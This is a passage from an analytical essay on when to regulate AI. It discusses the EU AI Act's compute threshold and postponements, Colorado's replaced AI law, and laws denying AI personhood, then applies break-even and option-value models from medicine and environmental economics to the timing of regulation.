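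Counting run-time computation as well would create a different problem. A developer trains a model once and can report the total, but run-time computation depends on the user, so the same model could be over the threshold for one user and under it for another. Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for most models and adding a lower one for models trained to benefit from long computation, though he admits this is more complicated. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the EU threshold as not addressing run-time computation, though one of the Act's recitals counts computation used to generate training data.

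The threshold has also become too broad. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ operations and two had passed 10²⁶. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Judging by these numbers, developers kept scaling up training, which seemed to have levelled off when Ord was writing. The EU threshold therefore covers a growing number of fairly ordinary models and may still miss a small model that someone runs for a very long time.

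*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. This would exempt ordinary models but make the rule easier to escape. By Ord's rule of thumb, any model between the old and new thresholds could match a model at the new threshold by using at most 27 times the usual run-time computation.

The drafters foresaw that the number would go out of date. The Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so without a new law. It can also designate smaller models individually, and developers can argue that theirs should be exempt. SB 1047 would similarly have let a state agency revise its figures from 2027. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, but Bertuzzi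 found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change. The EU's amendments in July left Article 51 as it was, and by September the Commission had still not used its power to update the figure from 10²⁵.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

A rule that rests on a moral judgement is harder to check than a threshold, which new evidence can show to be wrong. Several US states have made such a judgement about AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and forbid them to marry, own property or run a company.

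Legal personhood is different from sentience, which is the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure or suffering. A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Corporations are legal persons, but nobody thinks they are sentient. A legislator might deny personhood to AI simply to stop companies from blaming their software for harm, and that reason would hold even if some AI systems had feelings. Whether an AI system is sentient is a question of fact on which philosophers and scientists disagree, and Ohio's legislature cannot settle it by passing a law.

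If people later decided that some AI systems deserved legal standing, repealing a statute that denies it would be procedurally simple but politically harder. In Utah, repeal would take the votes of 38 of the 75 representatives and 15 of the 29 senators, plus the governor's signature. AI systems cannot vote, and companies that own them would resist losing control of valuable property. Until repeal, judges who might otherwise have extended recognition cautiously from case to case would have to follow the statute. Some users could push for repeal, since the fight to keep GPT-4o shows that people can become attached to an AI model. Some companies might also welcome a legal person that could take the blame for them.

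US states punish cruelty to animals without treating them as legal persons, and Utah could pass a similar law to protect AI systems without repealing anything. The Ohio bill would make such a law harder to justify, because the state would have declared AI systems unable to suffer.

Wrongly granting AI systems legal personhood might be harder to undo than a law that only denies it. If a state granted personhood to systems that feel nothing, those systems, or the companies behind them, could go to court to keep their rights. There is less reason for a law to declare that AI is not sentient, because legislators can hold companies responsible without it. A later repeal also would not help any systems that had suffered in the meantime.

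### Rules that protect established firms

A fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of a large firm's revenue. If a rule costs every developer $1 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million pays 20%. Furman warns that rules can become a "moat" around existing companies, and thinks people should be suspicious when big technology firms campaign for regulation. Their support doesn't prove that the rules are bad, since a firm might support a sensible standard because it already meets it.

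The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, shows that regulation can temporarily increase market concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google's and Facebook's, so market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, though it continued among advertising suppliers.

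The AI Act may also favour established firms through a transitional rule meant to make the law less disruptive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that if a manufacturer has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them. A rival that enters later must comply from its first sale. The manufacturer loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason to keep selling an old system when it could build a better one. Each time the rules are postponed, firms have longer to qualify for the exemption.

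### Benefits that never arrive

Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of American drug regulation is the best-known attempt to measure what a safety law prevents. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a system in which a new drug could go on sale unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time.

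Companies introduced about 41 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market. Based on this model, he estimated that the number would have stayed near its old level without the law. He then used demand for new drugs to estimate how much patients had lost, and subtracted what they had saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. To estimate the saving, he assumed that doctors learn from experience, so if many of the older drugs had been useless, their sales would have dropped after a few years. He found little sign of such drops. He put the net loss to patients as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

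Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law did slow innovation but was not the only cause of the decline.

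Peltzman's estimate of the saving looks weaker still. The FDA later had experts review drugs that it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years without noticing that they didn't work, so steady sales were poor evidence that a drug worked. The requirement to prove that drugs work is still law more than sixty years later, but few people now want to abolish it, so it may have lasted because it is good rather than because it is locked in.

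Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They argue that nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so if half as many are launched, users lose many future successes along with the failures. In their economic model, the law reduces what users gain from apps by about a third in the long run.

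Most of the apps that left had few users, so this loss comes mainly from apps that were never written, and Janssen and colleagues had to infer their value. They had no good comparison group, because the GDPR affected nearly the whole store at once. Google also tightened some of its own requirements for apps during 2018. They did not put a value on privacy, so if an app made money by selling people's locations without their knowledge, they count its disappearance only as a loss. The direction of the effect is believable, but the size is much less certain.

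There is little evidence on AI rules themselves. Furman writes that slower AI could mean more deaths from cancer, more car accidents and worse schooling, and he sensibly recommends weighing these harms against the risks of AI. But he supports his claim that EU rules have slowed European AI with a 2019 study of the GDPR and venture investment, published years before the AI Act. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure what they prevent.

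### Does lighter regulation bring an advantage?

Some opponents of regulation also argue that it would harm national security by slowing the United States down and letting China take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions behind it.

One assumption behind giving up safeguards for speed is that a technological lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that made this trade would soon have lost its lead and still lack the safeguards. Another assumption is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri cites research finding that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. The last assumption is that moving faster makes a country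 safer. Abiri argues that it would make the country less safe by spreading tools for disinformation and biological weapons and by encouraging developers to deploy systems they can't control.

This is a strong reply to the security argument, especially on how briefly a technological lead lasts, but it is weaker against the argument about lock-in. Abiri claims that well-designed rules can help innovation, but people who want to wait doubt that early rules will be well designed. Even if technological leads are short, a patient can still die while a bad rule keeps a useful system out of the clinic. Abiri shows that regulation probably does little harm to security, which makes it harder to argue that early rules do more harm than they prevent, but he doesn't address the other harms.

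### Why bad rules survive

Repealing a rule usually requires the agreement of several bodies, which political scientists call veto points. A group that benefits from the rule can keep it by persuading any one of them to block repeal. In the EU, the Commission has to propose the change, and then the Parliament and at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population, have to approve it.

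Once a rule exists, lawyers and auditors earn fees from it, and agencies gain staff to enforce it. Firms that have paid to comply can't get their money back, and repeal would save their newer rivals that expense. In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock described an extreme case. When a city limits the number of taxis, the first licence holders make large profits. They then sell their licences at a price that reflects those profits, so later owners earn only an ordinary return but would lose what they paid for the licence if the city abolished the limit.

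Rules also spread to other jurisdictions, and repealing a rule in one place does not remove the copies. To control costs, Congress pressed the states in 1974 to adopt certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital to show that an area needs a new facility before building it. Congress dropped the policy in 1986, but roughly two-thirds of the states still have some version, and existing hospitals often use these laws to object to competitors.

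Something similar has already happened with AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 1047 used the same figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the figure again that September in a transparency law, even though developers had by then begun to rely much more on run-time computation, which a training threshold doesn't count.

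### The AI Act's postponements

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and was to take effect in stages until August 2027. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the deadline practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

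In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls this the first substantive amendment to the Act.

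The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months and those for AI in products such as lifts and toys by twelve. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to when standards became available, but legislators chose fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same problem in 2027.

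Other changes loosened some rules and tightened others. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems in products will count as high-risk. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. This matters for the argument from character because the original duty was one of the few parts of the Act meant to build habits. Legislators also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The original Act had done too little here, since it had no such ban.

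The rest of the Act went ahead. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who had already criticised the AI Act for overregulation, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and writes that the EU had only gained more time. That is mostly fair for the high-risk rules, because legislators postponed the dates considerably but kept most of the duties. This is what one would expect if the details of a law are easier to change than its basic design.

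### Colorado's two laws

Colorado changed its law much more. In May 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The law would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent this. Those businesses would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact every year. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*, Governor Jared Polis and AI companies soon complained that the law went too far.

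Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the federal government joined the case, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. On 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements that were removed, including the duty of care, risk management programmes and annual assessments. The new law requires businesses to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain it within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a human with the authority to overrule the system.

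Colorado officials adopted detailed rules on 19 November, and the state's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A court order still prevents the state from enforcing it. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and the state can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

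| Rule | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain practices | February 2025 | In force, with new bans on intimate images and child abuse material |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU compute threshold | August 2025 | Still 10²⁵ operations |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Due in December 2027 |
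| EU rules for high-risk AI in products | August 2027 | Due in August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | February 2026 | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's replacement | January 2027 | Due on time, but a court order blocks enforcement |

### Correctable or premature?

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's new law as a shift of attention from the technology itself to its results, while Jones Walker calls the state the clearest case study of retreat from AI regulation. Both descriptions are partly right. The law does concentrate on individual decisions, but it drops companies' duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

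Revisions to early AI laws suggest that wrong rules do not always persist. Colorado replaced its AI law within two years, and the EU amended its AI Act about eight months after the Commission proposed changes. Both revisions were quick compared with policy changes on leaded petrol or hospital licensing.

But these were easy cases. The parts legislators changed most had not yet taken effect, so no agency had formed around them and few firms had an interest in keeping them. Powerful companies wanted them weakened, and in Colorado so did the federal government. A rule that protects large companies from competition would have much stronger defenders. The EU threshold, by contrast, was already in force, and it stayed the same even though the Commission could have changed it more easily than legislators could change the Act.

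Legislators made these revisions without learning whether the rules worked. Neither Colorado law has operated, so nobody knows whether annual assessments would have reduced discrimination. Legislators learned which duties businesses disliked and which deadlines they could not meet. This is useful, but people who prefer to wait hope to learn about AI's risks. A legislature can also remove a good rule under this kind of pressure, and the change would look the same as correcting a bad one.

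Whether the laws were premature is a separate question, since a law can be premature even if its errors are easy to fix and so do little harm. The EU's high-risk rules mainly suffered from a bad timetable. Legislators could have passed the same duties in 2024 with a later start date, and without a law the standards bodies might have had little reason to hurry. The compute threshold is a better candidate for a premature rule, since a short wait would have revealed the shift to run-time computation. But the Act allowed for changes to the number, so the larger fault so far is the failure to use that power. Colorado's first law is the strongest candidate, because its governor had doubts at the start and the state dropped the law's main duties before trying them.

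Even in Colorado, correcting the law had a cost. Some companies had spent money on compliance programmes for the 2024 law, while firms that ignored it saved theirs. Some had adopted a recognised risk management framework because it would have helped them defend themselves in court, but Jones Walker points out that the new law no longer rewards this. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least another twelve months before applying the new rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If firms come to expect delay, fewer will prepare for the next law, and its deadline will be harder to keep.

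## How to weigh the two errors

Colorado dropped the main duties of its first AI law within two years, while American companies delayed limits on leaded petrol for about fifty. Either kind of mistake can be brief or long-lasting. A legislature can't know in advance which one it is about to make, but it can weigh each by its likelihood and the harm it would do.

### The break-even probability

In the simplest case, a legislature can pass a rule now or wait until the evidence shows whether a risk is serious. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is serious, given what people know today.

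If the risk turns out to be slight, an early rule was needless. It costs *K*₁ before anyone finds this out, and a further *K*₂ if the legislature then fails to repeal it. If the chance of repeal is *r*, the average cost of a needless rule is

*K* = *K*₁ + (1 − *r*)*K*₂.

If the risk is serious and the legislature waited, people suffer harm *H*₁ during the delay. There is also a chance *e* that the harm has become entrenched by then, which adds *H*₂. The average cost of waiting is then

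*H* = *H*₁ + *eH*₂.

Assume for now that the early rule works fully and that the right choice costs nothing. An early rule then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pH*. The early rule is better when

*p* > *K*/(*K* + *H*).

Doctors have had the same formula since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how sure a doctor must be of a diagnosis before starting a treatment that would harm a healthy patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the answer depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 10%. The doctor can measure the harm in deaths or in days in bed, as long as the benefit is in the same units.

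Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, discuss using break-even analysis to assess AI rules when the costs and benefits are too uncertain for a standard cost-benefit study. Break-even analysis makes the task easier because legislators only need to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold, not estimate its exact value.

This table uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units, to show how the formula behaves. The starting values are *K*₁ = 10, *K*₂ = 100, *r* = 0.5, *H*₁ = 20, *H*₂ = 1,000 and *e* = 0.2. Each later row changes one thing and keeps the rest.

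| | *K* | Harm the rule prevents | An early rule is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60 | 220 | 21% |
| Chance of repeal rises to 90% | 20 | 220 | 8% |
| Chance of entrenchment falls to 2% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Rule prevents only 30% of the harm | 60 | 66 | 48% |

Two people could agree that the chance of serious harm is 30% and still disagree about the rule, because one puts the chance of entrenchment at 20% and the other at 2%. The main disagreement over AI laws may be about whether governments can correct their mistakes, even though the arguments often sound like they are about how dangerous AI is. Nobody has measured *e* or *r* for AI, and *e* matters a great deal because entrenchment accounts for 200 of the 220 units of harm.

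The last row assumes that the rule's own costs count only if the risk is slight. That is reasonable if a legislature that waited would have to pass the same rule later and bear its costs then. Doctors usually can't assume this, because a drug's side effects harm sick patients too. For a partly effective treatment, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the harm of the treatment by the harm it prevents in someone who is ill. The same calculation gives a threshold of 60/220, or 27%, for a rule that works fully, and 60/66, or 91%, for one that prevents 30% of the harm. A weak rule that adds costs of its own is therefore worth passing early only if the danger is almost certain.

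Some people reject this kind of weighing. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares two slogans from debates about AI, each with weak and strong versions. The strongest precautionary principle would ban an activity until science shows that it will do no damage, which puts the threshold close to zero. The strongest innovation principle would allow an activity unless someone makes a compelling case against it, which puts the threshold close to 100%. These two can't be reconciled, but the weak versions can, because both require decision-makers to count the losses from wrongly blocking a technology and from wrongly allowing it.

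### Where the idea of option value came from

The formula already includes one advantage of waiting. A legislature that waits finds out whether it needs the rule before adopting it, and avoids the burden of the rule if it doesn't. This freedom to decide after learning more is the option value of waiting.

Economists developed the idea to analyse the loss of natural land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity, even for people who don't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He argued that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often.

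Suppose a forest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 to future visitors, and farmland in its place would certainly be worth 10. On average the forest is worth 8, so a planner who has to decide now will clear it and get 10. A planner who can wait will keep the forest if it proves to be worth 16 and clear it otherwise, which gives an average of (16 + 10)/2 = 13. Learning is therefore worth 3. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) expresses this gain as the expected value of choosing after learning minus the highest expected value available when choosing before, a difference that can never be negative.

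Waiting usually means giving up some benefits, however. If the farmland would also have produced 2 units more than the forest during the wait, postponing the decision gains only 1 unit overall instead of 3. Both figures are called option value. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning, which is 3 here, from the net value of preserving the forest, which is 1.

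In a laboratory experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today. There are few estimates of the size of option value in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes one for forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

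### Rinehart's case for waiting

In these early examples the irreversible step was to build, so option value was a reason to hold development back. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats the law as the irreversible step. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a "real option", a term from finance for the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator can act now or wait for better information. When it acts, it gives up that flexibility, so a new rule has to do enough good to make up for the loss. This is Rinehart's reply to the many people who conclude that government should hurry because AI is moving faster than it is.

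He doesn't think waiting leaves people unprotected. He counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level that bear on AI. He also points to consumer protection law, the power to recall dangerous products and court decisions on discrimination by algorithms. In the formula, such laws reduce *H*₁ and perhaps *e*. He adds that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government, not hurried state laws, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

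Rinehart concedes that the regulator's flexibility looks like uncertainty to a company, and that companies sometimes ask for regulation just to know what the rules are. The formula leaves out this uncertainty. Including it would lower the threshold a little, because companies face it while the legislature waits, whether or not the risk proves serious.

Waiting counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful decision at the end. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which applies real options theory to companies adopting AI, cites this warning from management research. Software that ranks job applicants probably meets these conditions, because discrimination law already covers it, a bad system harms people a few at a time, and an employer can switch it off. An AI agent that can break into other companies' computers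 meets them less easily. The loss might not be limited, and the industry may have gained enough influence in the meantime to block a rule. Detection also helps only if it comes in time, which it did not at Hugging Face.

*Radical Optionality* accepts the case against overregulating now but recommends that governments meanwhile build the capacity to regulate competently. That capacity makes the right to act later more credible, and Rinehart largely takes that credibility for granted.

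### If nothing is learned

Waiting has no option value if the legislature will learn nothing more in the meantime. With the starting values and *p* at 15%, a little below the 21% threshold, an early rule has an expected cost of 0.85 × 60 = 51 if the evidence will settle the question. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.15 × 220 = 33, which saves 18 units.

Now suppose that no evidence ever arrives. Nobody finds out that a needless rule is needless, so nobody repeals it, and it costs the full 110 units. A legislature that waits can't tell whether it needs the rule, so it has to pass it on the same evidence as before or do without it. The expected costs become:

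- 94 if it passes the rule now (0.85 × 110)
- 118 if it passes the rule later (0.15 × 220 + 0.85 × 100)
- 153 if it never passes the rule (0.15 × 1,020)

With these numbers, passing the rule later is never the best choice. The legislature should pass the rule now if *p* is above about 10% and never pass it if *p* is lower.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the evidence will either settle the question during the delay or teach us nothing, waiting is better at *p* = 15% only if the chance of settling it is above about 58%. People who recommend waiting should therefore be able to say what they expect to find out, and how.

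Kaivanto reaches a similar result with a model from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to decide whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. If blocking a technology by mistake would do far less harm than allowing it by mistake, the regulator should block it at once. If it would do far more harm, the regulator should allow it. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. The width of this middle range depends on how well current science can distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones. If it can't distinguish them at all, the range disappears, and the regulator should avoid whichever error has the higher expected harm.

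The source of the knowledge also matters. Some of it comes with time alone, for instance as researchers develop better tests, which economists call learning by waiting. But a strict early rule would delay learning by doing, which depends on people using the technology. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* finds that the usual case for caution can vanish when only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information. The same reasoning applies to laws. If the only way to learn whether a legal duty works is to enforce it, a legislature that waits will learn about AI without finding out whether the duty works.

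### Two kinds of irreversibility

Rules can be hard to undo, and so can harm. The economist Robert Pindyck set out the consequences for environmental policy. A government that orders power stations to install filters can't get the money back, which is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution may stay in the air or a lake for decades, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, writes that the two "work in opposite directions", so an ordinary cost-benefit study that ignores both could be wrong either way. (The journal version appeared in 2000.)

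Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy costs $2 billion and stops a factory sector from emitting 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the stock decays annually. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual damage per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit study would recommend adopting it immediately.

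If the government can wait ten years, however, it has an even chance of never needing to spend the $2 billion. Pindyck compares what the government gives up by acting now with what it gains.

| | Given up by acting now | Gained by acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Pollutant decays half as fast | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
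| Government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |
| Damage proves to be $0 or $40 | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |

The second and third rows confirm that lasting damage and a reversible policy each favour early action. But partial reversibility may be worth nothing. In this example, if the government can recover less than 62.5% of the cost, it won't reverse the policy even when the damage proves to be low, because the equipment is already in place and still does some good. Repealing an AI law might also recover little of the money spent on it, as happened to companies that had prepared for Colorado's first one.

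In the last row, a worse possible outcome surprisingly strengthens the case for waiting. Pindyck explains that the average damage hasn't changed, and that only the good outcome affects the value of waiting. If the damage proves high, the government will still adopt the policy later, but if it proves to be zero, a government that acted early will have wasted $2 billion.

This reasoning assumes that the government can still act after ten years, which Collingridge doubted. In the example, even a modest chance of entrenchment changes the answer, because waiting is better by only $87 million with the starting values. If the damage proves high and the government can no longer act, it loses a policy that would have been worth a net $1.75 billion by then. After discounting and allowing for the even chance of high damage, the expected loss is $0.59 billion if the government is certain to lose its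 power to act. The worst outcome therefore matters again, and a chance of about 15% of losing that power is enough to make early action better.

In Pindyck's 1998 model, the government can adopt the policy at any time, and moderate uncertainty about future damage doubles the threshold for acting from $16 to $32 a ton. He notes that this result depends on how irreversible the policy is, and that treating all its costs as unrecoverable may be extreme. The result also depends on damage building up gradually, so that a short delay adds only a short period's pollution. Some AI risks build up gradually, such as the loss of skill among people who rely on a system, but others, such as the release of a dangerous model that anyone can download, do not. For those, greater uncertainty is not by itself a reason to wait.

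### Why reform needs a separate calculation

Ethical reform takes years, because schools, hospitals and companies need that long to change what people do. The formula assumes instead that protection begins as soon as a legislature acts. A hospital that waits for proof of danger before training its staff will not have them ready in time.

Suppose that powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years and that a reform takes three years. If the reform starts now, there is a 30% chance that AI will arrive in the first three years, while society is still unprepared. If the reform starts two years later, it will finish in year five, and the chance rises to 50%. A reform that takes twelve years will not finish in time whenever it starts, so delaying it does not change the chance that society will be unprepared.

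Only faster reform or slower AI would then help. Cutting the reform from twelve years to six would reduce the chance of being unprepared from 100% to 60%. Spreading the possible arrival of AI over twenty years would also reduce it to 60%. In that second case, delay would matter again, because waiting two years would raise the chance to 70%.

But this measure counts a reform that is nine-tenths complete as a total failure. If a reform makes steady progress and every part of it helps, we can instead estimate how much of it will be complete, on average, when powerful AI arrives.

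| Length of reform | Chance it is unfinished: start now | Chance it is unfinished: start in two years | Average share completed: start now | Average share completed: start in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 50% | 85% | 65% |
| 6 years | 60% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 12 years | 100% | 100% | 42% | 27% |

On the second measure, delay harms even the slowest reform. The better measure depends on the reform. A hospital where half the doctors are trained to question an AI system's advice is safer than one where none are. But an independent agency that has staff but no legal powers yet may be of very little use.

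Changing a whole population's norms may take fifteen to forty years. Smaller professional groups can change faster, so reformers who have to choose should probably begin with them. Slower reforms are still worth starting if a partly changed society is better off than an unchanged one.

Reform also has a lower break-even probability than its modest effects might suggest, because stopping it usually costs little. Suppose a training programme costs 5 units if it proves needless and prevents only 22 of the 220 units of harm in the first example. It is worth starting if *p* is above 5/(5 + 22), or about 19%, which is slightly below the threshold for a rule that prevents all the harm.

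### What the model leaves out

The formula treats *r* and *e* as separate, but both depend on how much political power the industry has. Easy repeal also has a downside, because the industry can use that power to get rid of rules that society needs. Raising *r* to 90% lowered the threshold from 21% to 8%, but if legislators also repealed two out of three needed rules as soon as they came into force, the threshold would return to 21%. On these numbers, making laws easy to repeal is still worthwhile under considerable lobbying, but not if legislators remove needed rules more often than that.

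Passing rules also takes time, and the AI Act took more than three years. If a legislature starts drafting a rule only when it has proof, the public will have no protection for years, and *H*₁ has to include the harm from that period too.

A legislature also has more than two choices. It can pass a narrow rule, demand information from companies or prepare a bill that it hopes not to need. Gibson and Tang use the same theory as Rinehart but lean the other way. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because AI might do near-existential harm, but should remain willing to delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule as evidence arrives. Both positions fit the formula. They differ mostly in their estimates of *H* and of how easily a government can change its policy.

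The formula requires an estimate of each error's cost, and Kaivanto argues that nobody can credibly make one for general-purpose AI because it has too many possible uses. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, and it needs a probability even where people have no good basis for one. Finally, it takes the spread of AI as given. Economists who model AI adoption instead let society choose how fast to adopt it, which affects both what people learn and how much harm they can still undo.

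## What formal models of AI adoption recommend

Economists have built several models in which society chooses how fast to adopt AI before it knows how harmful AI is. The recommended policies range from waiting decades to adopting AI at once, and most of the difference comes from whether a model assumes that society learns about AI's harms by waiting or by using it.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn more as time passes. The economy in their model has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology does damage each year, and some sectors can't go back to the old one. They suggest that schools might be unable to give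 up chatbots even after finding that chatbots harm students' learning.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Each quiet year makes people a little more confident, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the arrival rate λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8.4%, and after 40 it falls to 3.3%. The model assumes that μ falls this way whether or not anyone uses AI. They made this assumption partly for simplicity, but they also think people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

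Waiting has option value here, because a sector that has not switched can't get stuck. To see when a sector should switch, let *O* and *N* be what it would produce in a year with the old and the new technology, and let *h* and *g* be the rates at which the two grow. Let η be the chance that the sector can't switch back, δ the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of *N*, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. If AI suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

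*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *h*) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*)].

The left side is the extra output from using AI this year. The right side starts with the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is what society would then lose permanently, which is everything the old technology would have produced plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

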